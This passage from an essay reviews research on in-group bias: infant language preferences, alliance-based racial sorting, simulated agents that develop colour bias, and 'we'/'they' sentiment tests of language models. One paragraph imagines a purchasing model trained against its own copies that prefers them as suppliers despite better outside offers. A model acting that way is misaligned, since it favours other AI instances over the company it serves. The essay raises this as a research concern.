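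At most, the infants inherited a readiness to prefer people who sound like those around them, and experience determined whether that meant English or French speakers. Kinzler and colleagues agree that experience shapes the preference, and they say that any path from it to adult conflict may be long and indirect.

Even the preference may not be social. Kinzler and Spelke (2011) acknowledged that infants might look longer at some people because those people are easier for them to process. The toy experiment is better evidence of a social preference, but infants might also favour native speakers as teachers. In *Infants’ Selectively Pay Attention to the Information They Receive*, Marno, Guellai and colleagues (2016) propose that attending to native speakers helps infants learn about their own culture. A baby can learn what people eat and how they greet each other by watching a local, whether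 or not it feels any loyalty to her. The need to learn explains less well why young children also favour native speakers when giving things away, as Kinzler, Dupoux and Spelke (2012) reported in *‘Native’ Objects and Collaborators*.

Later experiments have not always found the looking preference. In a similar silent test with monolingual and bilingual infants, reported in *Who spoke that language?*, four-month-olds looked longer at the speaker of their native or dominant language, but six- and ten-month-olds showed no preference. In an experiment from *Infants Do Not Reliably Track When Bilingual Speakers Switch Languages*, 20 infants watched pairings of speakers and languages until their attention dropped. When the experimenters changed the pairings, only 11 of the 20 looked longer. An infant who has not linked a speaker to a language cannot prefer her for speaking it. These results make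 the looking preference a weak basis for claims about human nature, though they do not refute the toy experiment.

### Sorting people by race and by team

Adults notice race so readily that some psychologists thought they did so automatically in every situation. *Can race be erased?* (Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides, 2001) argued that people could not have evolved to do this. Human ancestors travelled mainly on foot and rarely moved their homes more than 40 miles, so they would almost never have met anyone of another race. But they did need to know who would side with whom. The paper proposed that people evolved to track alliances, and that they notice race where it has become a clue to those alliances.

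If so, people should pay less attention to race when something else predicts alliances better. To test this, the experimenters showed students photographs of eight young men from two rival basketball teams, each with two Black and two white players. The players traded 24 hostile remarks, each shown with its speaker's photograph for 8.5 seconds. In a surprise test, the students then had to match the remarks to the speakers. Most made many mistakes, which showed how they had grouped the players, because people tend to confuse members of the same group, whether they group by team or by race.

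On a scale from 0 to 1, sorting by race scored 0.67 and sorting by team 0.31 when all the players wore the same colour. When each team had its own colour, sorting by race fell to 0.49 and sorting by team rose to 0.79. In a repeat with new photographs, sorting by race fell from 0.57 to 0.15, no longer statistically significant. When the teams mixed men and women instead, sorting by sex stayed high, at 0.91 without team colours and 0.84 with them. Kurzban and colleagues concluded that less than four minutes in a social world where race did not predict alliances could greatly weaken a lifelong habit of sorting people by race.

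Replications by other researchers suggest a smaller effect. In *Can race really be erased?*, Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014) repeated the experiment online with 463 people, using a preregistered analysis. Team colours again reduced sorting by race, but the effect size was 0.09, compared with 0.18 and 0.28 in the original experiments, and its confidence interval only just excluded zero. An earlier replication by two other researchers had found a similarly small reduction that was not statistically significant.

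Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis*, found that comparing the two versions of the original experiment could not show what adding alliances did to sorting by race. The versions differed only in shirt colour, since both had racially mixed teams and players whose remarks revealed who was on which team. He also warned that the usual correction for chance errors had biased the original figures.

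Pietraszewski ran the missing comparison with 396 students. In the baseline condition, the speakers wore shirts in two colours and made hostile remarks, but nothing suggested that they belonged to teams. Separate groups of students saw speakers who differed in race or in sex.

| Condition | Sorting by race | Sorting by sex |
|---|---|---|
| No teams | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Football teams, colours hidden during recall | 0.53 | 0.82 |
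| Basketball teams, colours hidden during recall | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Basketball teams, colours visible during recall | −0.07 | 0.62 |

Students sorted less by race in every condition with teams, while sorting by sex fell less or not at all. The last row probably exaggerates the effect, because students could match a remark to a team and then look for the right shirt. The other rows still support the alliance hypothesis, though this confirmation is not fully independent because Pietraszewski had worked on the hypothesis with two of its original proponents.

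Experiments also suggest that an alliance can reduce sorting by race without having an enemy. Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, tested this with charity groups whose members all wore grey shirts. Evidence of cooperation within the groups cut sorting by race almost in half when the speakers were men and eliminated it when they were women.

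These experiments are good evidence that people can treat race as a replaceable clue to alliances. They are weaker evidence that people are born with a mechanism for tracking alliances, because the students had spent about 19 years learning that alliances matter. Any learner that tracks what predicts behaviour might pay less attention to race once team membership predicted behaviour better. The experiments also measure memory errors, and people can remember who is on which team without favouring either.

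### What people might inherit

People who call in-group preference innate may mean that humans inherit a readiness to sort people into groups, a sense of reward from belonging to one, or hostility towards outsiders. A person could have any of these without the others.

The readiness to sort people into groups has the most support as an innate trait. Besides the experiments on alliances, some evidence comes from infants too young to have learned much about politics. Pun, Birch and Baron found in 2016 that six-month-olds who watched a conflict between members of two groups expected the one from the larger group to win. Whether or not humans inherit this readiness, a language model can acquire a similar one without preferring either side, because information about which side a writer is on helps it predict the text.

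A reward for belonging would fit Turner's argument well, since genes could tie it to simple signals such as a smile or a familiar voice. It would also help explain why adults in minimal group experiments feel better about themselves after favouring their own group. But none of the experiments separates a reward for belonging from a liking for what is familiar. Elizabeth Spelke, who worked on the language experiments, once proposed an innate system for identifying members of one's own group. In her 2022 book *What Babies Know*, she instead described an innate social system concerned mainly with sharing experiences with other people.

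Base model training has no counterpart to the felt reward of belonging to a group, because being accepted by a group does not improve a model's predictions. Tuning can reward a model for pleasing raters, but raters who approve an answer are not admitting the model to a group. If human favouritism depends heavily on the reward of belonging, a model should be able to describe favouritism and act it out in character, but be less likely to keep it up when nothing in the prompt calls for it. Some other reward in training could still produce a group bias, as it can in simulated agents that never see human data.

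The claim that hostility to out-groups is innate has the weakest support. Kurzban and colleagues write that in-group favouritism appears in all human cultures alongside "outgroup indifference or hostility", but indifference is very different from hostility. The infant experiments cannot settle the matter either, because a baby who takes a toy from one woman rather than another may like her more without disliking the other.

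In 1999 the social psychologist Marilynn Brewer argued that people trust and favour fellow group members because human survival has long depended on cooperation within groups. She held that much discrimination comes from this favouritism, and that hatred of outsiders does not follow from loyalty alone but needs further causes, such as a perceived threat. The minimal group results mostly fit her view, but participants were also reluctant to give points to out-group members even when their own group would lose nothing, which is harder to explain as loyalty alone.

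If Brewer is right, hostility depends largely on circumstances and on what people tell each other about their rivals. Much of what they say is written down in propaganda, sermons, newspaper columns and accounts of old massacres. Hostility may therefore be easier to learn from text than the reward people feel from belonging to a group, even though it is less likely to be innate. A model trained on such writing can learn what each side accuses the other of and when the accusations tend to lead to violence, though it has not lived under the threats that made people believe them.

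## Group bias in simulated agents that never saw human data

Researchers have tested whether AI systems can acquire a group bias without human text by using simulated agents, simple programs that learn by trial and error or copy one another in an artificial world. If human text were the only source of the bias, these agents should treat every group alike. Designers control everything the agents experience, which they can't do with people, because adults in a minimal group experiment have spent years in families, schools and teams, and even a six-month-old has a brain shaped by evolution.

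### A preference for familiar colours

In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train 16 agents, eight red and eight blue. Each agent had its own neural network, which started with random parameters. Its only inputs were an 88-by-88-pixel image of its surroundings and a count of the items it was carrying. The agents had no built-in knowledge of what another agent or a group looked like. In *Learning agents that acquire representations of social groups*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) recommend this method because it lets representations of groups form during learning. The method therefore suits Turner's argument that people must learn a concept such as "my group" because genes cannot specify it.

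The agents moved around a flat world and picked up red, green and blue items. An agent with items could fire a beam at another one nearby, and both then earned a reward that depended on how well their collections matched. For each colour, the program multiplied the number of items one agent held by the number the other held, then added up the results. For example, an agent with three red items and one blue item would earn a reward of 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 with a partner holding two red items, and nothing with a partner holding two green ones. Agents earned more by collecting the same items as others, but the colour of an agent's body had no effect on the reward.

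The agents spent about half their episodes in a world where all eight players had the same body colour, and the other half in a mixed world with six players of one colour and two of the other. About four in five of the agents that a red agent met were therefore red.

Every 5 million steps, the researchers copied some of the agents, stopped the copies from learning, and tested them in a small arena with two stationary agents, one red and one blue. The copies more often approached the agent of their own colour. The agents also favoured their own colour during training, even when their side was outnumbered six to two.

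The bias came from the order in which the agents learned things. A new agent acts at random, and occasionally its beam hits a partner and earns a reward. The learning procedure then makes the agent more likely to approach whatever it saw just before. For a red agent, that is usually something red, so it learns to approach red shapes before it learns to approach blue ones.

Köster and colleagues repeated the experiment with only one kind of item in each episode. This ruled out the possibility that the red agents had settled on collecting green items and the blue agents on collecting red ones, which would have meant that partners of the same colour really were more rewarding.

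They also varied how much contact the two groups had. Groups that never met showed the largest possible bias, and the bias shrank as the groups were mixed more evenly. It also shrank when the researchers replaced red and blue with two similar shades of purple. The bias was very high when a wall let the groups see each other but not interact. It disappeared when most agents started in small cells where the only possible partner had the other colour.

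When the agents could interact with both colours, their bias also faded with further training, but Köster and colleagues report that it took longer to unlearn than to learn. They tracked the agents' choices in blocks of 30 million steps, so the bias could persist through a lot of training. This is probably because the bias reduces the experience that would correct it. An agent that mostly approaches its own colour rarely earns a reward from the other one, and agents of the other colour are mostly approaching each other. An unbiased agent can't overcome this alone. When the researchers put agents trained in an evenly mixed world among biased ones, the unbiased agents also ended up interacting more within their own colour.

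The bias could fade only because the agents could not avoid each other permanently and because both colours always gave equal rewards. Köster and colleagues call these ideal conditions. People can avoid a group they dislike by moving house, changing schools or going to a different pub.

In a further experiment, a single pixel identified each agent, and one agent in each group was a bad partner because interacting with it froze both agents for longer. Agents learned to avoid the bad partner in both groups when the delay was very long, and in neither group when it was short. At intermediate delays, they identified the bad partner in their own group more reliably than the one in the other group. An agent that cannot tell blue agents apart has to count a bad experience with one of them against all of them.

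The bias was stronger in runs where this difference was larger (*r* = 0.63 across 13 runs, and 0.58 in a version with a duller pixel). This fits the common complaint about prejudice that people see their own side as individuals and the other side as all the same. But 13 runs is a small sample, and the correlation does not show whether failing to tell individuals apart caused the bias or the reverse.

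Agents may also keep relying on colour when doing so lowers their reward. Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, trained agents in populations where an agent's appearance was correlated with how good a partner it was. All the agents relied heavily on appearance instead of the features that determined the outcome, although agents with a form of memory did so less. *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents* reports that agents would get more reward by choosing partners for their past behaviour than for their colour, but most never learned to do so. The better policy is hard to discover because an agent first has to find out how each partner behaves. These agents judged others by group rather than favouring their own, but the result shows that training for reward does not reliably remove a bias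 that lowers it.

### Fish raised in one tank

The red agents grew up mostly among red agents, so their choices could reflect a preference either for their own group or for what was familiar. Experiments on zebrafish separate the two. *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023) describes how biologists raised young zebrafish for several months with companions of one of two pigment types. When later given a choice, the fish preferred the type they had grown up with, regardless of their own pigment.

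McGraw and colleagues built a virtual version of this experiment. They raised four orange and four blue artificial fish in separate virtual cups for a million steps each. Each fish had a neural network and a camera on its head, and could swim forward and turn. The program rewarded the fish only for curiosity, which it calculated from how badly a fish predicted what it would see after it moved. The fish got no reward for staying together.

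The researchers then switched off learning and gave each fish 1,000 trials in a tank with an orange shoal on one side and a blue shoal on the other. On average, the fish spent 85.9% of their time near the familiar colour, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Five spent more than 90% of their time there, and the other three spent 55% to 63%. When all eight swam together, they separated by colour.

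The curious fish were rewarded for surprise but came to prefer the familiar. In an empty white cup, the other fish were the least predictable things to look at, so the curious fish learned to follow them and kept doing so after learning stopped. McGraw and colleagues stress that the preference depends on stopping at that point, because fish that kept learning would keep looking for something new and would probably not develop it. A later paper, *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2024), reports that such fish also developed social behaviour in more natural ocean settings.

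The evidence from the artificial fish has the same weakness as the evidence from the red and blue agents. Orange fish grew up only with orange fish, so their choices cannot show whether belonging to the orange group mattered to them or only familiarity did. The evidence from real zebrafish suggests that group membership need not matter. If familiarity explains the behaviour in all these cases, the agents acquired something that looks like in-group preference but involves no sense of membership, though it would still put outsiders at a disadvantage.

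### Prejudice that spreads by copying

A group bias can also spread through a population in which no individual learns from its own experience. *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018) describes a simulation of 100 agents that could give to one another and sometimes copied the strategies of successful agents. Each agent belonged permanently to one of several subpopulations, usually five. It also had a prejudice level α of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which could change. Its in-group was the agents in its subpopulation that had the same prejudice level.

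The agents rarely got anything back from those they had helped. They gave to earn a good reputation, which made others more willing to help them. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. Each agent had a general reputation and a separate one within its own group, both on a scale from −5 to +5.

1. The program picked a donor at random. With probability *S*, it picked the recipient from the donor's own group, and otherwise from outside it.
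2. The donor compared its reputation within its group with the recipient's reputation. If the recipient was an outsider, the donor first multiplied the outsider's general reputation by 1 − α.
3. The donor gave or refused, depending on whether the recipient's reputation was higher, equal or lower. A gift cost the donor 0.7 for every unit that the recipient gained.
4. A gift raised both of the donor's reputations by one point. A refusal lowered them by one point, unless the recipient had the lower reputation, in which case the refusal was legitimate.

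Suppose a donor whose in-group and general reputations are both 2, and whose prejudice level is 0.5, meets an outsider with a reputation of 3. The donor treats the 3 as 1.5 and refuses to give, because it follows the strategy that came to dominate, which was to give only to agents of equal or higher reputation. The refusal is legitimate by its own group's standards, so its reputation there stays at 2. Its general reputation falls to 1, because the general standard ignores prejudice and the outsider's reputation was higher than its own. An unprejudiced donor would have given up some of its own payoff to help the outsider, and both of its reputations would have risen to 3.

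After 5,000 rounds, the program added up what each agent had gained and given up. Each agent then had a 10% chance of replacing its strategy, including its prejudice level, with another agent's, and was more likely to copy agents that had done well. It copied from its own group with probability *P* and otherwise from the whole population. Random mutations occasionally changed parts of a copied strategy.

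When *S* and *P* could evolve too, a population that started without prejudice became prejudiced within 10,000 generations and came to interact and learn mainly within groups. Mutations produced a few prejudiced agents, who kept their resources instead of helping outsiders and still received help from each other. Unprejudiced agents kept helping outsiders who did not help them back. Cooperation flourished within groups, but agents lost the help they could have received from other groups.

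Whitaker and colleagues then fixed *S* and *P* in advance to find out what raised or lowered prejudice. More interaction within groups led to more prejudice, because prejudiced agents could then manage without a good general reputation. Copying from the whole population lowered average prejudice at every level of interaction. The following settings all produced a cooperation level of about 0.7 but very different amounts of prejudice.

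| Interaction within the group (*S*) | Copying within the group (*P*) | Average prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

Prejudice was hard to reverse. When all agents started out fully prejudiced, average prejudice fell with more subpopulations, but only when agents interacted very often with other groups (*S* = 0.1). With a single subpopulation, the few unprejudiced agents that arose by mutation all belonged to the same group, so nearly all the outsiders they met were prejudiced. With several, some outsiders were also unprejudiced and would help them.

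More prejudice also developed when the researchers split a population 90 to 10 instead of evenly. When prejudice gave agents in the small group an advantage, others in that group quickly copied it, and agents in the large group then copied them.

In Whitaker and colleagues' model, agents judge outsiders more harshly but add no bonus for their own group, which is closer to out-group hostility than to in-group preference. The agents' behaviour still resembles in-group preference, because refusing to give to outsiders keeps most of the giving within the group.

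The simulation shows that prejudice can spread without anyone intending it, but its designers built in the trait. Agents could discount outsiders or treat them neutrally, but could not evolve to favour them. If mutation picks each of the five levels equally often, a trait with no effect on payoffs would drift to an average of about 0.5. The averages of 0.6 to 0.7 are not far above that, so the near-absence of prejudice when groups mixed freely may be clearer evidence of selection.

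The discount moves every reputation towards zero, so it also improves bad ones. A prejudiced donor with α = 0.5 treats an outsider's reputation of −4 as −2, which is not what most people mean by prejudice.

Whitaker and colleagues chose a high cost of giving, and they note that a lower one would produce less prejudice because wasted gifts would harm the givers less. Still, their agents needed only to compare reputations and copy success to develop prejudice, and the researchers warn that the same could happen among autonomous machines that share resources with partners they may never meet again. Such prejudice would arise from the kind of unsupervised competition that Boudry and Friederich consider dangerous.

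Other modellers assume a bias from the start and study its effects. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), every agent belongs to class A or class B. An agent that receives a message adds a fixed amount *b* to its agreement with the message if the sender is in its own class, and subtracts *b* if the sender is in the other. Such a model can show how group bias affects a population's opinions, but not where the bias comes from.

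### Groups without labels

The agents in these simulations could sort one another by colour or subpopulation. In *The Emergence of “Us and Them” in 80 Lines of Code*, Gray, Rand and colleagues (2014) used agents that were identical at the start, with each pair having a closeness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In each round, the program picked a pair at random, and the closer the two were, the more likely they were to interact and to cooperate. If both cooperated, each gained 1 point, and if both defected, each lost 1. If only one cooperated, it lost 3 points and the other gained 3.

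Two rules then changed the closeness between agents. Under one of them, reciprocity, a pair became closer if both had cooperated and more distant if both had defected. With the reciprocity setting at 2, mutual cooperation halved the gap between a pair's closeness and 1, so a closeness of 0.70 rose to 0.85.

Under transitivity, two agents that had just cooperated compared their closeness to each of the other agents, and the one with the weaker opinion, meaning the value nearer to the neutral 0.5, changed it. If Fred's closeness to Carol was 0.62 and Bob's was 0.10, Fred would change his. With the transitivity setting at 2, it would fall by half, to 0.31, and Fred would go from liking Carol to avoiding her because Bob did.

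With 50 agents and both rules in force, completely separate groups formed at every setting the researchers tried, and members cooperated with one another and defected against outsiders. A few chance meetings early on determined who grouped together, because each success made the next one more likely and gossip then brought friends of friends together. The average payoff was 0 without reciprocity, 0.24 with reciprocity alone and 0.47 with both rules.

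Reciprocity and transitivity were enough to produce separate groups only when agents were neither too suspicious nor too trusting. Very suspicious agents remained isolated, while very trusting ones formed a single large group with no outsiders.

This is the simplest of the simulations and the furthest from in-group preference as psychologists define it. The agents tracked individuals and had no concept of a group, so although an observer could see the groups, no agent favored another for being in its group. Although the agents had no human data, their rules came from research on people. Psychologists had long observed that friends tend to share each other's likes and dislikes, and Gray and colleagues wrote that tendency into the program.

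Agents in such models can form groups around something other than their most obvious differences. In a model by Hales, agents had a fixed ethnicity but could join and leave cultural groups, and they came to identify their in-group mainly by the changeable cultural markers. The students in Kurzban and colleagues' experiments likewise sorted people less by race once shirt colours marked the teams.

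### What this means for language models

These agents developed group bias through ordinary learning and selection, without human data, so group bias in an AI system does not prove that the system inherited it from people. Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute their agents' favouritism in the minimal group experiment to patterns absorbed from human social data, but the favouritism alone does not establish that cause.

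The simulations nevertheless explain that result poorly, because in all of them the bias builds up over many encounters or generations. A red agent prefers red partners because red partners have rewarded it thousands of times. A language model given a new, arbitrary group label in a prompt has no such history with that group. If it favours the group immediately, it is more likely drawing on something it learned in training, and human text contains many examples of people siding with their own group.

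Unlike a bias learned from human data, one that arises independently should be absent or weak at first, grow with repeated dealings, and favour whichever partners the system has dealt with most successfully. Suppose a company used reinforcement learning to train a purchasing model to negotiate, mostly against copies of itself. The model might learn to deal smoothly with its copies before it learned to deal with anyone else, and then prefer them as suppliers even when others offered better terms. This could happen even if nobody taught it loyalty and its training text contained no tribalism. Köster and colleagues' results suggest that this is possible in principle, but they did not test anything like it.

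Text could also create unequal familiarity. The red agents came to favour red partners without encountering anything hostile about blue ones. Similarly, a model trained on a great deal of text about one nation and very little about another might describe individuals from the first in detail and those from the second only in general terms. The bias would then come from human data even if no human author was prejudiced. This makes it harder to trace a model's bias to human attitudes, because the amount of text about a group and the tone of that text may have separate effects.

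In Köster and colleagues' simulation, further experience eventually removed the bias, while McGraw and colleagues' fish kept their preference because they had stopped learning. Language models whose parameters stay fixed after release are closer to the fish in this respect. If a developer stopped training while such a bias was still strong, later conversations with members of other groups would not reduce it.

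These examples show that group bias can arise without human data, but they are weak evidence of how often it would arise in realistic conditions. The simulated worlds contain between eight and about a hundred agents, each with a few possible actions, and the designers decide which strategies succeed. Agents that meet outsiders often enough, or that lose little by giving, end up with much less bias.

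None of the agents is a language model. A language model has already read a vast amount about loyalty, betrayal and fairness before it interacts with others, and that knowledge could speed up the growth of a bias or prevent it. Even if a language model formed an entirely new stereotype during those interactions, this would not show that the bias arose independently of human data, because the model might have learned from people how stereotypes form.

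## Tests of how language models write about "us" and "them"

Years before modern chatbots, researchers were finding group attitudes in programs trained on human text. These programs gave each word a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts had similar vectors. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test to measure the attitudes reflected in these vectors.

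### Word associations and retold stories

The test compares two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, by how close they lie to pleasant and unpleasant words. Closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Each target word *w* gets the score

mean cos(*w*, pleasant words) − mean cos(*w*, unpleasant words).

*Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) explains that the two sets of targets would score nearly the same if the vectors were unbiased. In practice flowers score higher than insects, which is harmless, but the test also works on people's names. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) confirmed Caliskan and colleagues' finding that European-American names lie closer to pleasant words than African-American names do, but found no clear difference of this kind between men's and women's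 names. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) reported that the vectors consistently reproduced known biases from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories.

Word vectors do not belong to a group, so these results show which groups web text describes most favourably overall, not whether each writer favours their own. Even if every writer praised their own group equally, the vectors would associate praise most strongly with whichever group wrote the most.

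Another kind of experiment resembles the game of telephone, in which each person passes a message to the next. *From Storytelling to Facebook* describes a version with 1,080 British participants in chains of three. One story, about a disease outbreak in a hospital, included a disgusting detail about the source of the infection in half of its chains and a neutral detail in the other half. Such experiments show that people tend to pass on negative information more than positive information, and details that fit a stereotype more than details that contradict it.

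In 2023 Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave the same kind of material to a language model. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that many of the human biases also appeared in the model's summaries. A model with these biases could make gossip about outsiders nastier with each summary. But it would presumably do the same to gossip about anyone else, because it selects for negative and stereotypical content regardless of which group the gossip is about.

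### Two thousand sentences from each model

Hu and colleagues tested for in-group preference more directly with pronouns, since "we" refers to the writer's own group, whatever that group is. They collected 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are" from each of 77 models, including versions of GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

For 56 of the models, the prompt was just the two opening words. This doesn't work with most chatbots. GPT-4 typically replied that the message seemed to have been cut off, and when asked to finish the sentence, it produced near-copies of "We are ready to tackle any challenge that comes our way." The researchers gave chatbots a random sentence from the web as context before asking for a new sentence with the required opening. They discarded very short sentences and any that shared five consecutive words with another, which usually removed 40%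 to 70% of the output.

A separate program, trained to judge the tone of tweets, then labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. Ten other ways of classifying the sentences gave broadly similar results.

For each model, Hu and colleagues fitted the equation

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β₁ · *we* + β₂ · *variety* + β₃ · *length*,

where *p* is the probability that a sentence is positive, and *we* is 1 for a "We are" sentence and 0 for a "They are" sentence. The other two terms adjust for how varied the words are and how long the sentence is. The quantity *e*^β₁ is an odds ratio. A value of 1 means that the pronoun makes no difference, and a value above 1 means that "we" sentences are more often positive. A second equation does the same for negative sentences, with "they" in place of "we".

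Across the 56 models that received only the opening words, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher for "we" than for "they", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher for "they" than for "we". All but four of these models showed the positive gap, and all but six showed the negative one. The positive gap did not grow with model size, and the negative gap grew only very slightly.

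### What the odds mean

When "we" sentences have 93% higher odds of being positive than "they" sentences, the percentage that are positive is higher by a smaller factor. Suppose 30% of a model's "they" sentences are positive. The odds are then 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.93 gives odds of about 0.83 for "we" sentences, so 0.83 / 1.83, or about 45%, are positive. The gap is about 15 percentage points. Multiplying the 30% itself by 1.93 would wrongly give 58%, a gap of 28 points.

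The real figures are close to this example. The table below gives percentages for all 56 models combined and for three individual models, calculated from counts in an earlier version of the paper by Hu and colleagues. The last column gives their odds ratio for negative sentences, which they call outgroup hostility.

| Model | "We" positive | "They" positive | "We" negative | "They" negative | Odds ratio (negative) |
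|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 models | 48% | 32% | 12% | 22% | 2.15 |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 48% | 27% | 14% | 28% | 2.34 |
| LLaMA-13B | 66% | 44% | 2% | 14% | 7.90 |
| text-bison@001 | 49% | 50% | 9% | 10% | 1.03 |

Overall, the models wrote more positive than negative sentences about "them". "Outgroup hostility" here means only that negative sentences were more common after "they" than after "we", which is weaker than hostility in the ordinary sense.

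The ratio can be misleading. LLaMA-13B, an early Meta model, has one of the highest scores in the study, 7.90, because it wrote almost nothing negative about "us". It wrote only about half as many negative sentences about "them" as the small GPT-2 model did.

The test also has no neutral baseline, so a gap between "we" and "they" could come from unusual warmth towards "us", unusual coldness towards "them", or both. Sentences with another opening, such as "You are", might help to separate these explanations, although "you" has its own conventions.

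### Models compared with human text

To compare the models with people, Hu and colleagues took sentences with the same openings from four collections of training text. The odds of a positive sentence were 68% higher for "we", and the odds of a negative sentence were 70% higher for "they". These averages depend on which collections are used. In the earlier version of the paper, the increase in odds ranged from 36% to 97% for positive sentences and from 43% to 121% for negative ones.

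Of the 56 models, 44 did not differ significantly from the human average in how much they favoured "we", and 42 did not differ significantly in their negativity about "they". These results do not show that the models match the human average, because a test can fail to detect a real difference. The 44 models have odds ratios from 1.30 to 2.40. The 42 include text-bison@001, a Google model that wrote roughly as many negative sentences about "us" as about "them".

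When Hu and colleagues pooled all the sentences, both gaps were significantly larger in the models' text than in the human text. Two families of models allow a closer comparison, because the four collections include The Pile, the training text for the Pythia models, and a replica of GPT-2's training text.

| Text | Odds ratio, positive "we" | Odds ratio, negative "they" |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (human text) | 1.97 | 1.43 |
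| Eight Pythia models | 1.88 to 2.40 | 1.79 to 2.85 |
| Replica of GPT-2's training text | 1.92 | 1.66 |
| Four GPT-2 models | 2.16 to 2.53 | 1.80 to 2.45 |

All twelve models had a higher ratio for negative "they" sentences than the corresponding human text. The models seem to amplify the bias in the data, but their sentences are not quite comparable with the human ones. In a human document, "They are" usually follows an earlier mention of whoever or whatever "they" refers to. The models started from "They are" with no earlier text, so they may have drawn on a different mixture of contexts. The sampling method also excluded the least likely next words, which could make common patterns even more common.

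### Real conversations

Completing a two-word prompt is an odd task, so Hu and colleagues also looked for sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are" in two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains over half a million conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models. Together they supplied 20,754 such sentences by models and 4,641 by users.

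In the models' sentences, the odds of a positive tone were 80% higher for "we", and the odds of a negative tone were 57% higher for "they". For users' sentences, the figures were 86% and 158%. Users and models favoured "us" to a similar degree, but users were considerably harsher about "them".

These results show that the pattern occurs in ordinary use, but not that the models produce it unprompted. If a user asks for a plumbing firm's cover letter, the model will write about how reliable "we" are, and if a user asks for help complaining about the neighbours, it will write about how noisy "they" are. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the users' own bias may have influenced the models.

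In the controlled test, with a random web sentence as context, GPT-4's odds ratios were 1.04 for positive "we" sentences and 1.00 for negative "they" sentences, so it showed no detectable bias. ChatGPT's sentences in WildChat, which come from GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, had ratios of 1.71 and 1.40. The older model or the users' requests might explain the difference. Hu and colleagues also suggest that tuning may restrain a model less over a long conversation than in a single reply. Researchers would have to classify the users' requests to separate these explanations.

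### Whether the pronouns measure group bias

The test treats "they" as an out-group, but the word does not have to refer to a rival group, or even to people. One model in the study described "them" as the true brothers, cousins and sisters of everyone. Another wrote that they were in the business of collecting a fee for research. Neither sentence implies that "we" and "they" are on opposing sides.

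A small experiment by Hu and colleagues strengthens this objection. They gave the smallest GPT-2 model prompts such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are", and did the same for men, Republicans, Democrats and Cambridge students. Both versions of a prompt describe the same group, and only the speaker's relation to it changes. The odds ratios were still in line with those for the prompts that named no group, so the gap does not depend on a contrast between two groups. People may simply describe a group more kindly when they belong to it, which is a kind of in-group preference that need not involve rivalry.

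The gap may also arise because organisations advertise themselves with "we are", while "they are" is common in reviews, news reports and complaints.

Hu and colleagues partly tested this explanation by sorting the sentences from 51 models into 60 topics and adding topic to their equation. The topics of "we" and "they" sentences did differ, but after the adjustment 44 of the 51 models still favoured "we" and 37 were still more negative about "they". Pleasanter topics in "we" sentences therefore don't fully explain the bias. But sentences on the same topic can still differ in genre. A hotel's description of itself and a guest's complaint about the hotel could fall under the same topic, and the hotel's description would still be more positive.

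The tone of a sentence can also differ from its attitude to the group. One model wrote a sentence in which "we" apologise for an inconvenience and then refuse to change the terms of a contract. The classifier labelled it negative, although it sounds like a company defending its own interests. A sentence that pities "them" could also be labelled negative without being hostile. Such errors may partly cancel out over thousands of sentences, but a larger sample will not help if apologies are much more common after "we" than after "they".

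The results also depend on the text before the prompt, more than a stable attitude should. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues gave several base models part of a conversation between a person and an AI assistant, followed by a second person's request for help completing a sentence. Some favoured "us" less than before, while all showed substantial negativity about "them". The researchers suspected that the conversations, some of which contained negative attitudes to other groups, had influenced the answers.

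*Large language models act as if they are part of a group* (Savcisens, 2025), a commentary on the study, attributes the bias to prejudice in the training data. The human web text supports that explanation because it contains the same pattern. The experiment doesn't fully support the title, though. A prompt that begins "We are" already requires the model to write as a member of some group, and most of the models then wrote as group members usually do.

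### Repeats on newer models

All the models in Hu and colleagues' study predate 2025, and the closest repeat of it on newer models is in Chinese. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 297,600 responses from ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, Tencent's Hunyuan and Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba released in 2025. Some prompts used only the pronouns, and others named one of 240 social groups, as in "As X, we are" and "As X, they are".

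Three automatic classifiers labelled the tone of each response, and their majority label matched the researchers' own judgement in 83.5% of 200 sentences checked. Nearly all the models were more positive about "us" and more negative about "them", but many of the odds ratios were only between 1.0 and 1.2. If 30% of "they" sentences were positive, a ratio of 1.2 would mean that 34% of "we" sentences were positive, compared with 45% at the ratio Hu and colleagues found.

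The smaller gaps do not show that newer models are less biased, because the language, the classifiers and the mix of models also differed. Liu and colleagues also put a neutral sentence before the prompt to stop tuned models from refusing, which may have changed what the models wrote.

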